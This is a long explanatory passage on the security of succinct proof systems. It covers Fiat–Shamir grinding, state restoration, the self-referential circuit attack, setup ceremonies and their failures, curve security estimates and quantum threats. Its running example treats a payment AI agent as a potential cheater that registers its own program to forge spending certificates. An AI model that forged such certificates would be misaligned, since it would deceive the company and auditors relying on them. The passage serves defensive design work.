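The first term covers grinding. Each query gives the attacker at most one fresh set of spot checks, and each set favours the attacker with probability at most ε, so by the union bound the chance that any of T queries succeeds is at most Tε. The other term covers attacks on the Merkle tree. T hash outputs form about T²/2 pairs, and each pair collides with probability 2^−λ. An attacker can also collect many roots whose challenges it already knows, then look for a suitable table that hashes to one of them, which succeeds with a probability of the same order.

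With 256-bit hashes and T = 2⁸⁰, the second term is 2⁻⁹⁴. With 128-bit hashes, it reaches 1 at T = 2⁶³, which makes the bound useless. A designer can also use the formula to choose parameters. To keep an attacker with 2⁸⁰ queries from succeeding with probability above 2⁻⁴⁰, the designer can limit each term to half of that, or 2⁻⁴¹. The protocol then needs a live error of at most 2⁻¹²¹, and the hashes need at least 203 bits.

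Chiesa and Yogev proved that the collision term is larger than necessary if every hash in the tree includes its position, because one collision then helps the attacker only slightly. Under a mild condition on λ, their new term grows in proportion to T instead of T². In an example with attackers limited to 2¹²⁸ queries and a success probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, the new term reduced the proof size from 675 to 496 kilobytes. They left multi-round protocols, which practical systems use, for later work.

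These bounds are theorems that hold even against attackers with unlimited computing power, as long as they make fewer than T hash queries. The transformation also preserves knowledge soundness. Because a prover has to query the random function on every part of its Merkle tree, an extractor with access to those queries can recover the table from them without rewinding the prover.

### Why many rounds are dangerous

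Suppose a protocol has 128 rounds, and a cheating prover needs a favourable challenge in every round, with probability 1/2 each time. In a live exchange, its chance of success is 2⁻¹²⁸, the level designers usually aim for. In a certificate, the prover can vary its first message until the first challenge is favourable, which takes two tries on average. It then keeps that message and does the same in the next round. After 128 rounds, it has computed about 256 hashes and has a valid certificate for a false statement.

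The attack works because the prover can keep the favourable coin tosses it already has. If all 128 tosses came from a single hash, the prover would need about 2¹²⁸ tries to make them all favourable at once. Ben-Sasson and colleagues model this as a state restoration attack, in which the prover can return the verifier to any earlier state and receive a fresh challenge. They proved that b steps of such an attack can multiply the live error of a k-round protocol by up to the binomial coefficient "b choose k + 1", and that the loss is this large for some protocols. For two rounds and a live error of 2⁻¹²⁰, the bound exceeds 1 at b = 2⁴¹. Attema, Fehr and colleagues (2026) point out that the transformation was first used for three-message protocols, while many recent systems have more rounds and in general suffer a larger loss.

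Nethermind's *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs Part 1* warns that repeating a protocol in parallel, one of the usual ways to reduce a live error, has the same problem. Suppose a protocol has two challenges with error 2⁻⁴⁴ each, and one lucky challenge is enough for a cheating prover to succeed, as in sum-check. The live error is about 2⁻⁴³ for one run and 2⁻¹⁷² for four parallel runs. But an offline attacker can grind the first messages until two of the four runs are lucky, which takes about 2⁸⁵ tries. The attacker then keeps those messages and grinds the next ones until the other two runs are lucky, which takes about 2⁸⁸ tries. Four runs therefore give 88 bits of protection instead of 172.

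Designers rule out such surprises by proving round-by-round soundness. A protocol has round-by-round soundness error ε if one can label every unfinished conversation as doomed or not doomed so that three conditions hold.

- A conversation about a false statement is doomed at the start.
- Whatever message the prover sends in a doomed conversation, the next random challenge leaves it doomed except with probability at most ε.
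- The verifier rejects every conversation that is still doomed at the end.

An attacker with T queries then has at most T chances to escape a doomed state, so it succeeds with probability at most T · ε plus the collision term, regardless of the number of rounds. *On Round-By-Round Soundness and State Restoration Attacks* (Holmgren, 2019) proved that round-by-round soundness is equivalent to soundness against state restoration attacks.

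Sum-check has a low round-by-round error. A conversation is doomed while the current claim is false, and each challenge changes it to not doomed with probability at most d/q. For the earlier example with 20 rounds, degree 3 and a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, the round-by-round error is about 2⁻¹²², slightly better than the live error of 2⁻¹¹⁸. The coin-tossing protocol has a round-by-round error of 1/2 because, however its conversations are labeled, some coin toss has to take the prover from doomed to not doomed. A certificate's security therefore depends on its weakest round and is not determined by a live error of 2⁻¹²⁸ on a data sheet.

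### Bits of security in computing time

An attack that makes T hash queries and succeeds with probability p needs an expected T/p queries per success. A certificate has b bits of security if no attack needs fewer than about 2^b queries per success. Since p is at most T · ε, where ε is the round-by-round error, an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ gives 100 bits of security, provided that the hashes are long enough. Collisions limit λ-bit hashes to about λ/2 bits of security, so a 128-bit security target requires 256-bit hashes.

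The time needed to compute 2^b hashes depends on the attacker's equipment. The table assumes two hypothetical setups, one with a thousand machines that each compute a billion hashes per second and one with a million machines that each compute a trillion.

| Bits | Hashes | At 10¹² per second | At 10¹⁸ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 seconds | about a microsecond |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38,000 years | 14 days |
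| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 billion years | 40,000 years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10¹⁹ years | 11 trillion years |

If an attacker can hash a thousand times faster, the defender needs about ten more bits for the same protection. The figures somewhat understate the attacker's work, because one try usually takes more than one hash. They apply only to attackers without quantum computers. At the faster speed, 80 bits would hold for two weeks, which is too short for a certificate that protects large payments for years.

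The payment system can also limit the attacker's time. If it chooses the one-time number in the statement and requires an answer within a minute, the agent can't start grinding for that invoice before it receives the number. At 10¹² hashes per second, the agent gets about 2⁴⁶ tries, so its chance of forging a proof with 80 bits of security is about 2⁻³⁴, or one in 17 billion. This protection fails if the agent picks the number or if the certificate has to convince an auditor who was not there at the time.

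### Grinding bits

Designers can make each try take more work. Before deriving the query positions, the prover has to find a number that, hashed together with the conversation so far, gives an output starting with g zero bits, which designers call grinding bits. This takes about 2^g hashes, and the verifier checks the result with one. An honest prover does this search once per certificate, but a cheating prover has to repeat it for every try, so the expected work of a forgery at this step rises by a factor of 2^g.

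In the simplified spot check where half of the entries are wrong, each query contributes one bit. A designer who wants 100 bits can use 100 queries, or 80 queries and 20 grinding bits. The honest prover needs about a million hashes to solve the grinding puzzle, which takes a millisecond at a billion hashes per second. Using 20 fewer queries saves up to 15 kilobytes of Merkle paths for the first table alone.

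The error of the spot check remains 2⁻⁸⁰, though, and a prover could still solve the puzzle by luck. Arnon and Yogev (2025) note in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* that a single guess solves this kind of puzzle, also used in Bitcoin, with probability 2⁻ᵍ. The bit count still holds because it measures expected work. But a puzzle placed before the query positions does not protect the earlier rounds. If a folding challenge has an error of 2⁻⁴⁴, the attacker can grind that challenge instead, without needing a lucky set of queries.

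### Real hash functions are not random functions

A truly random function on long inputs has no short description, but a real hash function such as SHA-256 is a short program that anyone can run or build into another program. An attacker might exploit this even if the hash function itself has no weakness.

Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that some cryptographic schemes are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function. Goldwasser and Kalai (2003), in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*, showed the same for the Fiat–Shamir transformation by constructing secure three-round identification schemes that it turns into insecure digital signatures, whichever hash function it uses.

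Arnon and Yogev illustrate the trick with a toy protocol. The prover fixes a program and commits to a witness, and the verifier then sends a random challenge. The verifier accepts if the program's output matches the claimed output or contains the challenge. The second condition is harmless in a live exchange, because no program fixed in advance can predict a random challenge. Once the challenge is a hash, a cheating prover can choose a program that computes this hash, and the verifier accepts.

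Nobody would put such a rule into a real system, and for two decades most cryptographers regarded these counterexamples as curiosities. Then *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) presented an attack on a protocol that nobody had designed to fail. The protocol combines GKR, the chain of sum-checks through a layered circuit, with a short commitment to the witness. Close variants are in practical use, for example in the proof system Expander.

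In this protocol the verifier treats the circuit's claimed outputs as values of a polynomial and checks that polynomial at a challenge point r. With two outputs, the polynomial is the line that takes the two values at 0 and 1. The challenge r is the hash of the claimed outputs, the commitment to the witness and a digest of the circuit. The attacker builds a circuit that does the following.

1. It reads its witness as the digest of some circuit.
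2. It computes the commitment to this witness.
3. It hashes the digest, the outputs (0, 0) and the commitment, and calls the result γ.
4. It outputs γ and γ − 1.

The attacker claims that some witness makes both outputs 0, which is false because the outputs always differ by 1. The attacker uses the circuit's own digest as the witness. Step 3 then hashes the same values that the verifier hashes, so γ = r. The line through the true outputs is γ − X, which is 0 at X = r, and the line through the claimed outputs is 0 everywhere. The two lines therefore agree at r, the only point the verifier checks. For example, if the hash were 4 modulo 7, the true outputs would be 4 and 3, and the line 4 − X would be 0 at X = 4. All remaining claims are true, so the attacker can prove them honestly.

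A circuit cannot easily contain its own digest, because writing the digest into the circuit would change the digest. Supplying the digest as a witness input avoids this apparent circularity.

The attack always works on the first try, whichever hash function the designer picks, as long as the system accepts circuits deep enough to compute the hash and the commitment. A larger field or longer hashes would not help. The theorem in the random oracle model is still correct, but it assumes that the circuit cannot compute the hash function, and the circuit in this attack does compute it.

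### Agents that bring their own program

If the company fixes the invoice policy and compiles it itself, the agent chooses only the invoice data and the witness. The basic attack then fails because the agent cannot insert the hash function into the circuit. Khovratovich and colleagues also think the attack does not apply to certain very simple circuits that have one standard form.

An agent that supplies its own program can cheat much more easily. If the payment system accepts proofs that "the program with this digest produced this result" and lets the agent register any program, the agent meets the attack's main condition, because it can choose the computation with the hash function in mind. Keeping the circuit fixed does not always prevent the attack. Khovratovich and colleagues sketch versions in which the circuit is a general interpreter and the malicious program is part of the witness,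 though these versions are less practical or need further assumptions about the commitment.

A malicious supplier of policy software could also attack. Khovratovich and colleagues show how to turn almost any circuit into another that computes the same function but allows a false proof of one output chosen in advance. A company that tested the altered policy on every possible invoice would find nothing wrong. To protect itself, it would have to inspect how the circuit computes its answers, or compile the policy from source code it trusts.

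Cryptographers disagreed about how much the result matters in practice. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the paper exciting as theory but expects no real-world attacks, since the circumstances remain highly contrived. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* (2025) warns that idealised models can create confidence in schemes that are entirely insecure in practice. For agents, Schneier's objection is persuasive only where someone other than the agent chooses the program, because an attacker who writes the program can contrive whatever circumstances the attack needs.

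Polyhedra, the company behind Expander, introduced mitigations after Khovratovich and colleagues told it about the attack. The researchers suggest ensuring that the circuits a system accepts cannot compute its hash function, either by using a deeper hash function or by allowing only shallower circuits. They don't know whether this is secure. Arnon and Yogev call this approach highly impractical, because designers want simple hash functions and proof systems that can handle large circuits.

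Arnon and Yogev propose a repair in which the prover must solve a puzzle before each challenge and include the solution in the hash. To predict the challenge, a circuit would have to solve the puzzle itself, and the designer makes the puzzle harder than any computation the circuit can perform. The verifier only has to check the solution. The puzzle must be of a stricter kind than the one used for grinding bits, so that a lucky guess doesn't help. They prove their version secure in a model where circuits may query the random function, a model in which the ordinary transformation fails. The proof covers only three-message protocols, so it doesn't apply to sum-check and GKR, which have many rounds.

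The 2025 attack exploits the fact that a GKR prover never commits to the intermediate steps of the computation. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026), a preprint from August, extends the attack to a different class of protocols, in which a program generates the constraint system to be proved. If the first challenge depends only on the program's text, a cheating prover can first prepare a conversation that the verifier will accept, then have the program generate constraints to match. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. The remedy is to compute the first challenge from the generated constraints instead of the program. Fenzi proves that the system is then as sound as the underlying protocol is for constraints not generated by a program. Operators of a payment system that accepts programs from agents should therefore check what its proof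 system hashes to produce the first challenge.

### Proofs that verify other proofs

An agent that works for hours may take millions of steps, too many for one proof. The prover can cut the record into segments and prove each one separately. It can then merge two proofs into one by writing a recursive proof, which shows that it checked both and found them valid. Repeating this leaves one short proof for the whole record.

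If an attacker with a given budget can forge each of 2²⁰ segment proofs with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the union bound gives at most

2²⁰ · 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰

for the chance that at least one is a forgery. The merging steps add almost as many proofs again, which raises the bound to 2⁻⁷⁹. For separate certificates in the random oracle model this is pessimistic, because an attacker has to divide its hash queries among them. If T counts all its queries, T · ε already bounds the total chance of escape, however many certificates there are.

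Recursion depends on knowledge soundness. Strings that pass as segment proofs almost certainly exist even for false segments, so a merging proof has to show that the prover found such strings, not only that they exist. The security proof justifies this by extracting the two lower proofs from the top one, then the proofs below those, and so on down the tree. With 2²⁰ segments there are 20 levels of merging. If each extraction took ten times as long as the prover it started from, the last one would take 10²⁰ times as long as the original prover, which is too long for the hardness assumption to apply. An extractor that only reads the prover's hash queries would avoid this growth, but it exists only in the random oracle model.

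That model does not fit recursion. To check a segment proof, the verifier recomputes its hashes, so a merging circuit has to contain the hash function. A random function has no program to put into a circuit, so the designer has to use a real hash function such as SHA-256, and the theorem about random functions then no longer covers the lower proofs. Arnon and Yogev instead give circuits special gates that query the random function, but they cite inherent limits on what succinct proofs can achieve in that setting. Their theorem therefore assumes a suitable interactive protocol.

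Recursion also rules out the simplest defence against the 2025 attack, which is to forbid circuits that compute the proof system's hash function. Merging proofs requires such circuits, and Khovratovich and colleagues remark that they are common for this reason. This does not make an honest merging circuit vulnerable, because the attack needs a circuit built to produce a favourable challenge. But the security of a recursive proof also depends on the assumption that the real hash function remains safe inside the circuits. The payment system could avoid this assumption by checking all 2²⁰ segment proofs itself, which would take about 17 minutes at one millisecond each.

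## The hardness assumptions under the main families of proof systems

Most proof systems rely on a good hash function and on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard for a cheating agent to solve. Nobody has proved this for any of the problems in use. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard because many capable people have tried and failed to solve them, in some cases for decades and with large sums of money at stake. That is evidence, but one new idea can still make a problem easier than expected, as happened with a popular elliptic curve in 2016.

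### A secret point in the setup

Pairing-based systems produce the shortest proofs. They use a group of points on an elliptic curve and rely, as Schnorr's protocol does, on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to recover s from g^s. Some curves also have a pairing, a function e that allows one multiplication in the exponent:

e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab).

KZG commitments, named after Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg, use a pairing to commit a prover to a polynomial without a Merkle tree. PLONK, a widely used proof system, usually relies on them.

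1. The setup picks a random secret number τ and publishes g, g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on up to g^(τ^D).
2. The prover commits to a polynomial f by computing g^f(τ). It can do this from the published values and the coefficients of f, without knowing τ.
3. To show that f(a) = b, the prover divides f(X) − b by X − a, which leaves no remainder exactly when the claim is true. It sends g^q(τ), where q is the quotient.
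4. The verifier uses the pairing to check, in the exponent, that f(τ) − b = (τ − a) · q(τ).

The check is the same random-point test as in the live exchange, except that the setup fixes the point τ in advance and hides it. A prover that chooses its polynomials without knowing τ passes with a false claim only if τ is a root of a nonzero polynomial. With D = 2²⁰ and a group of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, the probability of this is about 2⁻²³⁴. Almost all the risk is therefore that someone learns τ.

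Someone who knows τ can forge a proof without a real quotient. Take f(X) = 2X + 3 modulo 17 and let τ be 4, so that f(1) = 5 and f(τ) = 11. A forger who wants to claim f(1) = 6 needs a number q with 11 − 6 = (4 − 1) · q. The number 13 works, because 3 · 13 = 39, which is 5 modulo 17. The forger sends g¹³ and the verifier accepts. In the invoice example, a person who knows τ could make a certificate for any amount and any supplier.

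Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, has even shorter proofs, with only three group elements A, B and C. The verifier checks one equation,

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(X, γ) · e(C, δ),

in which X combines the public inputs, such as the invoice number and the amount, and α, β, γ and δ are group elements from the setup. The setup uses secret numbers to produce them, and these again allow forgery. In fact, the proof that Groth16 is zero-knowledge depends on this. It shows that someone with the secrets can produce proofs without a witness that look exactly like honest ones. An auditor therefore cannot recognise a forged certificate by inspecting it.

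### Setup ceremonies

A group of people can create τ together so that no one learns it. The first participant publishes powers of a secret number τ as above. The next picks a secret s and raises g^τ to the power s, g^(τ²) to the power s², and so on. The results are the powers of a new secret, τ · s. Each participant also proves that their update is valid, and the public can check the record.

The final secret τ is the product of all the contributions, so an attacker needs every one of them. Under the "one honest participant" condition, nobody knows τ if even one participant chose a random number and deleted it. No record can prove that anyone deleted a number, so organisers try to attract many participants who are unlikely to conspire. Ethereum's 2023 ceremony for KZG commitments collected more than 140,000 contributions.

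A company that runs its own payment system can also contribute, and then it has to trust only itself, but an outside auditor who did not take part still has to trust someone who did.

PLONK can use one set of powers for every policy up to a certain size. Groth16 needs a second phase for each circuit. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes this phase as the one that randomises δ. If the company writes its limit of 10,000 pounds into a Groth16 circuit and later raises it to 12,000, it has to repeat the second phase. Making the limit a public input avoids this.

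### Knowledge assumptions and idealised groups

Keeping τ secret is still not enough for a security proof. The estimate of 2⁻²³⁴ assumed that a cheating prover builds its group elements from polynomials, but it might produce them another way. Designers exclude this with a knowledge assumption. In a simple version, the prover receives g and h = g^a without knowing a, and has to produce two group elements c and d with d = c^a. The obvious method is to choose a number x and set c = g^x and d = h^x. The assumption is that for every efficient program that succeeds, an extractor with access to the program's code and random choices could obtain such an x.

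In *From Extractable Collision Resistance to Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments of Knowledge*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2011) proposed a more general assumption of this type, that there are hash functions whose outputs nobody can produce without knowing an input. They noted that the only earlier candidate outside the random oracle model relied on an elaborate assumption tailored to one protocol.

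Knowledge assumptions are harder to test than most others. Anyone who can factor large numbers can refute the assumption that factoring is hard by publishing the factors. To refute a knowledge assumption, someone would have to show that no extractor exists for a certain program, and no simple contest can settle that. A long record without refutation is therefore weaker evidence that a knowledge assumption is true.

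Many newer proofs use the algebraic group model instead. In this model, an attacker that outputs a group element must also reveal how it combined the elements it had received to produce it. For KZG, this combination gives the coefficients of a polynomial. If a false claim passes the check, τ must be a root of a known nonzero polynomial. Its roots are easy to find, so the attacker could have computed τ from the setup, which would solve a version of the discrete logarithm problem. Georg Fuchsbauer, Eike Kiltz and Julian Loss proved Groth16 secure in this way in 2018. As with the random oracle model, the theorem does not cover attackers that ignore the model's rule.

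### How BN254 lost its margin

The curve BN254, also called alt_bn128, is popular because Ethereum has built-in operations for it. The best general method for finding a discrete logarithm in a group of 2²⁵⁴ elements takes about 2¹²⁷ steps, so designers originally rated the curve at roughly 128 bits of security.

But the pairing also lets attackers move the problem from the curve into a finite field whose elements are 12 · 254 = 3,048 bits long, where the number field sieve is faster than the general method. In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster version of the sieve for this kind of field. Later estimates put BN254 at roughly 100 to 110 bits of security. At the lower figure, an attack takes less than a hundred-millionth of the computation that designers had expected.

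The published powers of τ help an attacker too. Jung Hee Cheon showed in 2006 that if d divides the group's size minus one, an attacker who has g, g^τ and g^(τ^d) can find τ about √d times faster than by the general method. For BN254 with 2²⁸ published powers, the number of operations falls from 2¹²⁷ to about 2¹¹³. The sieve still takes fewer, so the overall estimate does not change.

Many newer systems use BLS12-381, whose larger field makes the sieve slower. Estimates of the curve's security range from just under 120 bits to about 126. A company that chooses a pairing-based system should treat any such estimate as provisional and leave a margin.

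### Setups that failed

So far, the failures in practice have come from the setups. Several systems accepted false proofs, or could have, because someone got the parameters wrong. Nobody has publicly solved a discrete logarithm on either curve.

Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides payments with zero-knowledge proofs, disclosed the best-known case in February 2019. Its first proof system was a pairing-based design from 2014. The published setup instructions told participants to compute some group elements that the prover didn't need, and an attacker could have used these to forge proofs and create unlimited coins. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found the flaw in March 2018, and the company quietly removed it that October by switching to Groth16. The setup ceremony had gone as planned, but the mistake was in its instructions, so having one honest participant gave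 no protection. The design had been published without a complete security proof, relying instead on its similarity to an older system.

The company found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. But zkSecurity counts it among the vulnerabilities whose exploitation nobody can confirm or rule out, because the system's privacy hides forged payments as well as honest ones.

The first attack on record to take money through a failed setup happened in February 2026. Veil, a private payment service, used Groth16 to check that each person withdrawing money had made a deposit. A common software tool gives γ and δ the same starting value, and the second phase of the setup ceremony is supposed to change δ, but Veil's developers never ran that phase. When γ = δ, the verifier's equation no longer keeps the public inputs separate from the prover's own element C, so anyone could get false claims accepted.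 The attacker withdrew 0.1 ether 29 times in one transaction, taking about 5,000 dollars in total.

The same omission affected Foom, a lottery, a few days later. zkSecurity says well-meaning hackers emptied its contracts before a thief could, and values the funds at 1.4 to 1.5 million dollars. Rekt News' anonymous article *Default Settings* gives 2.26 million and adds that Veil later recovered all its funds, partly because the attacker returned the money. Another Rekt News article, *the unfinished proof*, reports that one party legitimately kept 320,000 dollars of Foom's money. zkSecurity's *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* counts only Veil as a malicious exploit of a live system and says no malicious theft of a million dollars has happened yet.

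Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because honest proofs also pass under an unfinished key. Rekt News reports that Veil had hired auditors, but their assignment excluded the contract that checked the proofs. The company in the invoice example should therefore have someone check the verifier key, including how its developers produced it, before the payment system accepts certificates under that key.

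### Discrete logarithms without a ceremony

Halo2, which Zcash uses for its newest type of private payment, avoids the ceremony. Its public parameters are group elements G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ that anyone can recompute by hashing public strings. The prover commits to a polynomial with coefficients a₁, …, aₙ by computing the product G₁^a₁ · G₂^a₂ · … · Gₙ^aₙ.

It then proves the polynomial's value at a point with an inner-product argument, which resembles FRI's folding. In each round, the prover sends two group elements, the verifier sends a challenge, and the prover uses the challenge to combine the two halves of its coefficient list into one list half as long. For 2²⁰ coefficients, this takes 20 rounds and 40 group elements, or about 1,280 bytes. A complete proof is a few kilobytes long.

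A prover can open a commitment in two ways only if it knows a relation between the parameters. If G₂ were G₁⁵, for example, adding 5 to the first coefficient and subtracting 1 from the second would not change the commitment. Finding such a relation is as hard as computing discrete logarithms. Halo2 uses the Pasta curves, which have about 2²⁵⁴ elements and no efficient pairing into a small field, so the sieve doesn't help an attacker and the estimate stays near 127 bits. Since Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed elliptic curves for cryptography in 1985, nobody has found a faster classical attack on well-chosen curves.

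The drawback is slower checking, because the verifier has to combine all n parameters at the end, which takes about a million group operations in this example. Halo2 can postpone this step for many proofs and do it once for all of them.

### Hash-based and lattice-based systems

FRI and its successors rely on a hash function for which collisions are hard to find and which behaves like a random function. Their only other assumptions are the code theorems and conjectures about spot checks, so they need no group. Researchers published collisions for MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017, while no known attack breaks the full version of SHA-256. Many proof systems use newer hash functions such as Poseidon because they need fewer constraints inside a circuit, but cryptographers have studied these for only a few years.

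Hash-based proofs are long. In the earlier example, 100 Merkle paths of 736 bytes take about 74 kilobytes for the first table alone. STIR, from 2024, reduces the number of queries by lowering the rate each round. Suppose a protocol starts with 2²⁰ data values in a table of 2²³ entries and cuts the degree to a quarter in each round. FRI also cuts the table to a quarter, so the rate stays at 1/8. STIR only halves the table, so the rate falls to 1/16 and then to 1/32. WHIR, from the same year, combines this idea with sum-check and makes the verifier faster still.

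Lattice-based systems commit to data by multiplying a list of small numbers by a public random matrix modulo q. If two different lists gave the same result, subtracting one from the other would give a nonzero list of small numbers that the matrix turns into zeros. The numbers have to be small because linear algebra would otherwise find such a list quickly. Miklós Ajtai introduced this problem in 1996, and nobody has solved it efficiently at the sizes in use. Recent systems such as LaBRADOR and Greyhound have proofs of roughly 50 to 60 kilobytes.

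In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that would have solved an important class of lattice problems. Two readers found an error within about a week, and Chen acknowledged that the claim no longer held. These problems are still assumed to be hard, but the episode shows how quickly confidence in that assumption could change.

| Family | Assumption | Setup | Model of the security proof | Resists known quantum attacks | Typical proof size |
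|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | discrete logarithms on a pairing curve, with a knowledge assumption or idealised group | secret, partly repeated for each circuit | generic or algebraic group | no | 128 to 192 bytes |
| PLONK with KZG | the same | secret, reusable | algebraic group and random oracle | no | about 0.5 to 1 kilobyte |
| Halo2 | discrete logarithms | public | random oracle, often with algebraic group | no | a few kilobytes |
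| FRI, STIR, WHIR | secure hash function | public | random oracle | yes | tens to hundreds of kilobytes |
| Lattice-based | short solutions are hard to find | public in most designs | random oracle | yes, as far as anyone knows | about 50 kilobytes and up |

### The Gentry–Wichs theorem

Every family in the table relies on an idealised model or a knowledge assumption. In 2011 Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved a theorem that largely explains why.

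Cryptographers call an assumption falsifiable if a referee can test it in an efficient game. For instance, the referee might send a large number and check whether the challenger returns its factors. Almost all standard assumptions are falsifiable. To base a proof system on one of them, a cryptographer normally writes a reduction, a program that uses any successful forger to win the referee's game. The reduction is "black-box" if it only runs the forger and looks at its output.

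Gentry and Wichs showed that no black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption can prove adaptive soundness for a succinct non-interactive argument that covers general witness claims. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) notes that the theorem requires certain true and false claims to be very hard to tell apart. Barhoush, Morimae and colleagues (2026) summarise the theorem's proof in four steps in *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions*.

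1. Take true and false claims that nobody can tell apart, even with a great deal of computing time. Attach an honest certificate to each true claim. Because certificates are short, an observer could search through all of them, so they cannot help much in telling the claims apart. It follows that one can attach strings to the false claims in such a way that the two collections still look alike.
2. These strings must pass the verifier's check, since otherwise the verifier could tell the collections apart. A forger that outputs false claims with such strings therefore breaks the proof system. It may take an astronomically long time to find them, but a black-box reduction has to work with any forger.
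3. Replace the forger with a fast program that outputs true claims and honest certificates. The reduction cannot notice the difference.
4. The reduction therefore still wins the referee's game. But the reduction and the fast program are both efficient, so together they break the assumption without any forger. The assumption was false from the start.

The theorem rules out one way of proving succinct arguments secure, but it doesn't show that they are insecure. Barhoush and colleagues note that others have extended the theorem to quantum reductions.

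The invoice policy needs knowledge soundness because of its signatures, and this property faces a further barrier. Campanelli, Ganesh and colleagues (2022) found in *Impossibilities in succinct arguments* that no succinct argument can have a black-box extractor in the standard model, where hash functions and groups are not idealised. An extractor has to look inside the prover or use the powers an idealised model gives it.

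Later work avoids the theorem by dropping one of its conditions. In 2014, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters built a succinct argument that is sound only for claims fixed before the setup, so it lacks the adaptive soundness that a payment agent's certificates need. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai later based on falsifiable assumptions.

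In 2024 Waters and David Wu achieved adaptive soundness with obfuscation and an additional function that they can build from discrete logarithms or factoring. Their reduction runs in time exponential in the length of the witness, which is long enough to check whether a claim is true, so step 3 of the argument fails. The underlying problems must therefore resist much longer attacks, which requires larger parameters. These constructions are far too slow for practical use.

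*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) avoids the problem in the same way for computations with little memory. Its security proof builds a table of every state the computation could reach at each step and uses it to determine whether the claim is true. The table grows exponentially with the memory. 20 bits of memory allow about a million states, while 100 bits allow more than 10³⁰.

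Progress here is easy to overestimate. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find a bug in a claimed succinct argument for general witness claims, whose security was supposed to rest only on the hardness of a lattice problem.

### Why deterministic computations escape

Some claims have no hidden witness, such as "this program, run on this public input, gives this output." Anyone can test such a claim by running the program. The theorem does not apply here because the reduction can also tell true claims from false ones. The soundness of a proof system for such claims is itself a falsifiable assumption, since the referee can rerun the program to confirm that a certified claim is false. Barhoush and colleagues make the corresponding point about quantum computations that a quantum computer can decide efficiently.

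In 2021 Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin constructed succinct arguments for deterministic computations from learning with errors, a standard lattice problem, without an idealised model. An agent's certificate could in principle rest on this better foundation if the policy needs only public data, such as the amount and a full list of approved suppliers. So could a certificate that a public AI model gave a particular answer to a public question. If the statement contains only a hash of the supplier list or of the model's weights, the claim becomes "some data with this hash give this result", which again involves a witness.

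Existing systems such as Groth16 and FRI do not use this construction, so their certificates still depend on the assumptions in the table even if the policy is deterministic.

### What a quantum computer could forge

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that computes discrete logarithms efficiently. It would break every system in the first three rows of the table, but it needs a machine far larger than any that exists. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates the resources needed to attack secp256k1, the 256-bit curve behind Bitcoin's signatures. One version of the attack uses at most 1,200 logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive basic operations. Another uses at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.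 A machine of the type Google builds would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and about 18 to 23 minutes.

*Quantum Horizon* (2026) compares these estimates with one from 2017 of about 2,330 logical qubits and 230 billion gates. Better algorithms alone have since cut the gate count by a factor of more than 2,500. A more conservative estimate from 2022 was that breaking the curve within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits. The largest current machines in the paper's comparison have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and the best demonstrations of logical qubits reach about a hundred.

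Babbush and colleagues did not make detailed estimates for the curves used in succinct proofs. They expect that breaking the Pasta curves would take about the same quantum resources as breaking secp256k1, and that BN254 would take only moderately more. BLS12-381 would need a somewhat larger quantum computer. Moving to much bigger curves would delay an attack only a little, because the resources Shor's algorithm needs grow slowly with curve size.

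Proof systems that rely on published powers of a secret τ are vulnerable to what Babbush and colleagues call an on-setup attack. An attacker uses a quantum computer once to recover τ from these powers, and can then use an ordinary laptop to forge certificates for every policy that uses the same setup. Even a slow quantum computer would do, because the parameters stay public for years.

An honest ceremony doesn't protect against this. Avoiding a ceremony doesn't generally protect against it either. Babbush and colleagues list Bulletproofs, which also has public parameters but needs no ceremony, among the vulnerable protocols. They describe Zcash's newest payment type as resilient to attacks on its parameters. It has no leftover secret for an attacker to recover, but its proofs still depend on the hardness of discrete logarithms on the Pasta curves.

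For hash-based systems, the main quantum tool is Grover's algorithm, which searches 2^b possibilities in about 2^(b/2) steps. In theory, it would halve the bits of security against grinding. But the steps must run in sequence, so a hundred machines working in parallel are only ten times as fast as one. Suppose a quantum computer could evaluate SHA-256 in one microsecond, an assumption that Babbush and colleagues call fantastical in discussing Bitcoin mining, a similar search. One machine would then take about 36 years to grind through 100 bits of security, nearly 600,000 years for 128 bits, and only 13 days for 80 bits. A lower bit count therefore leaves less margin for unexpected advances.

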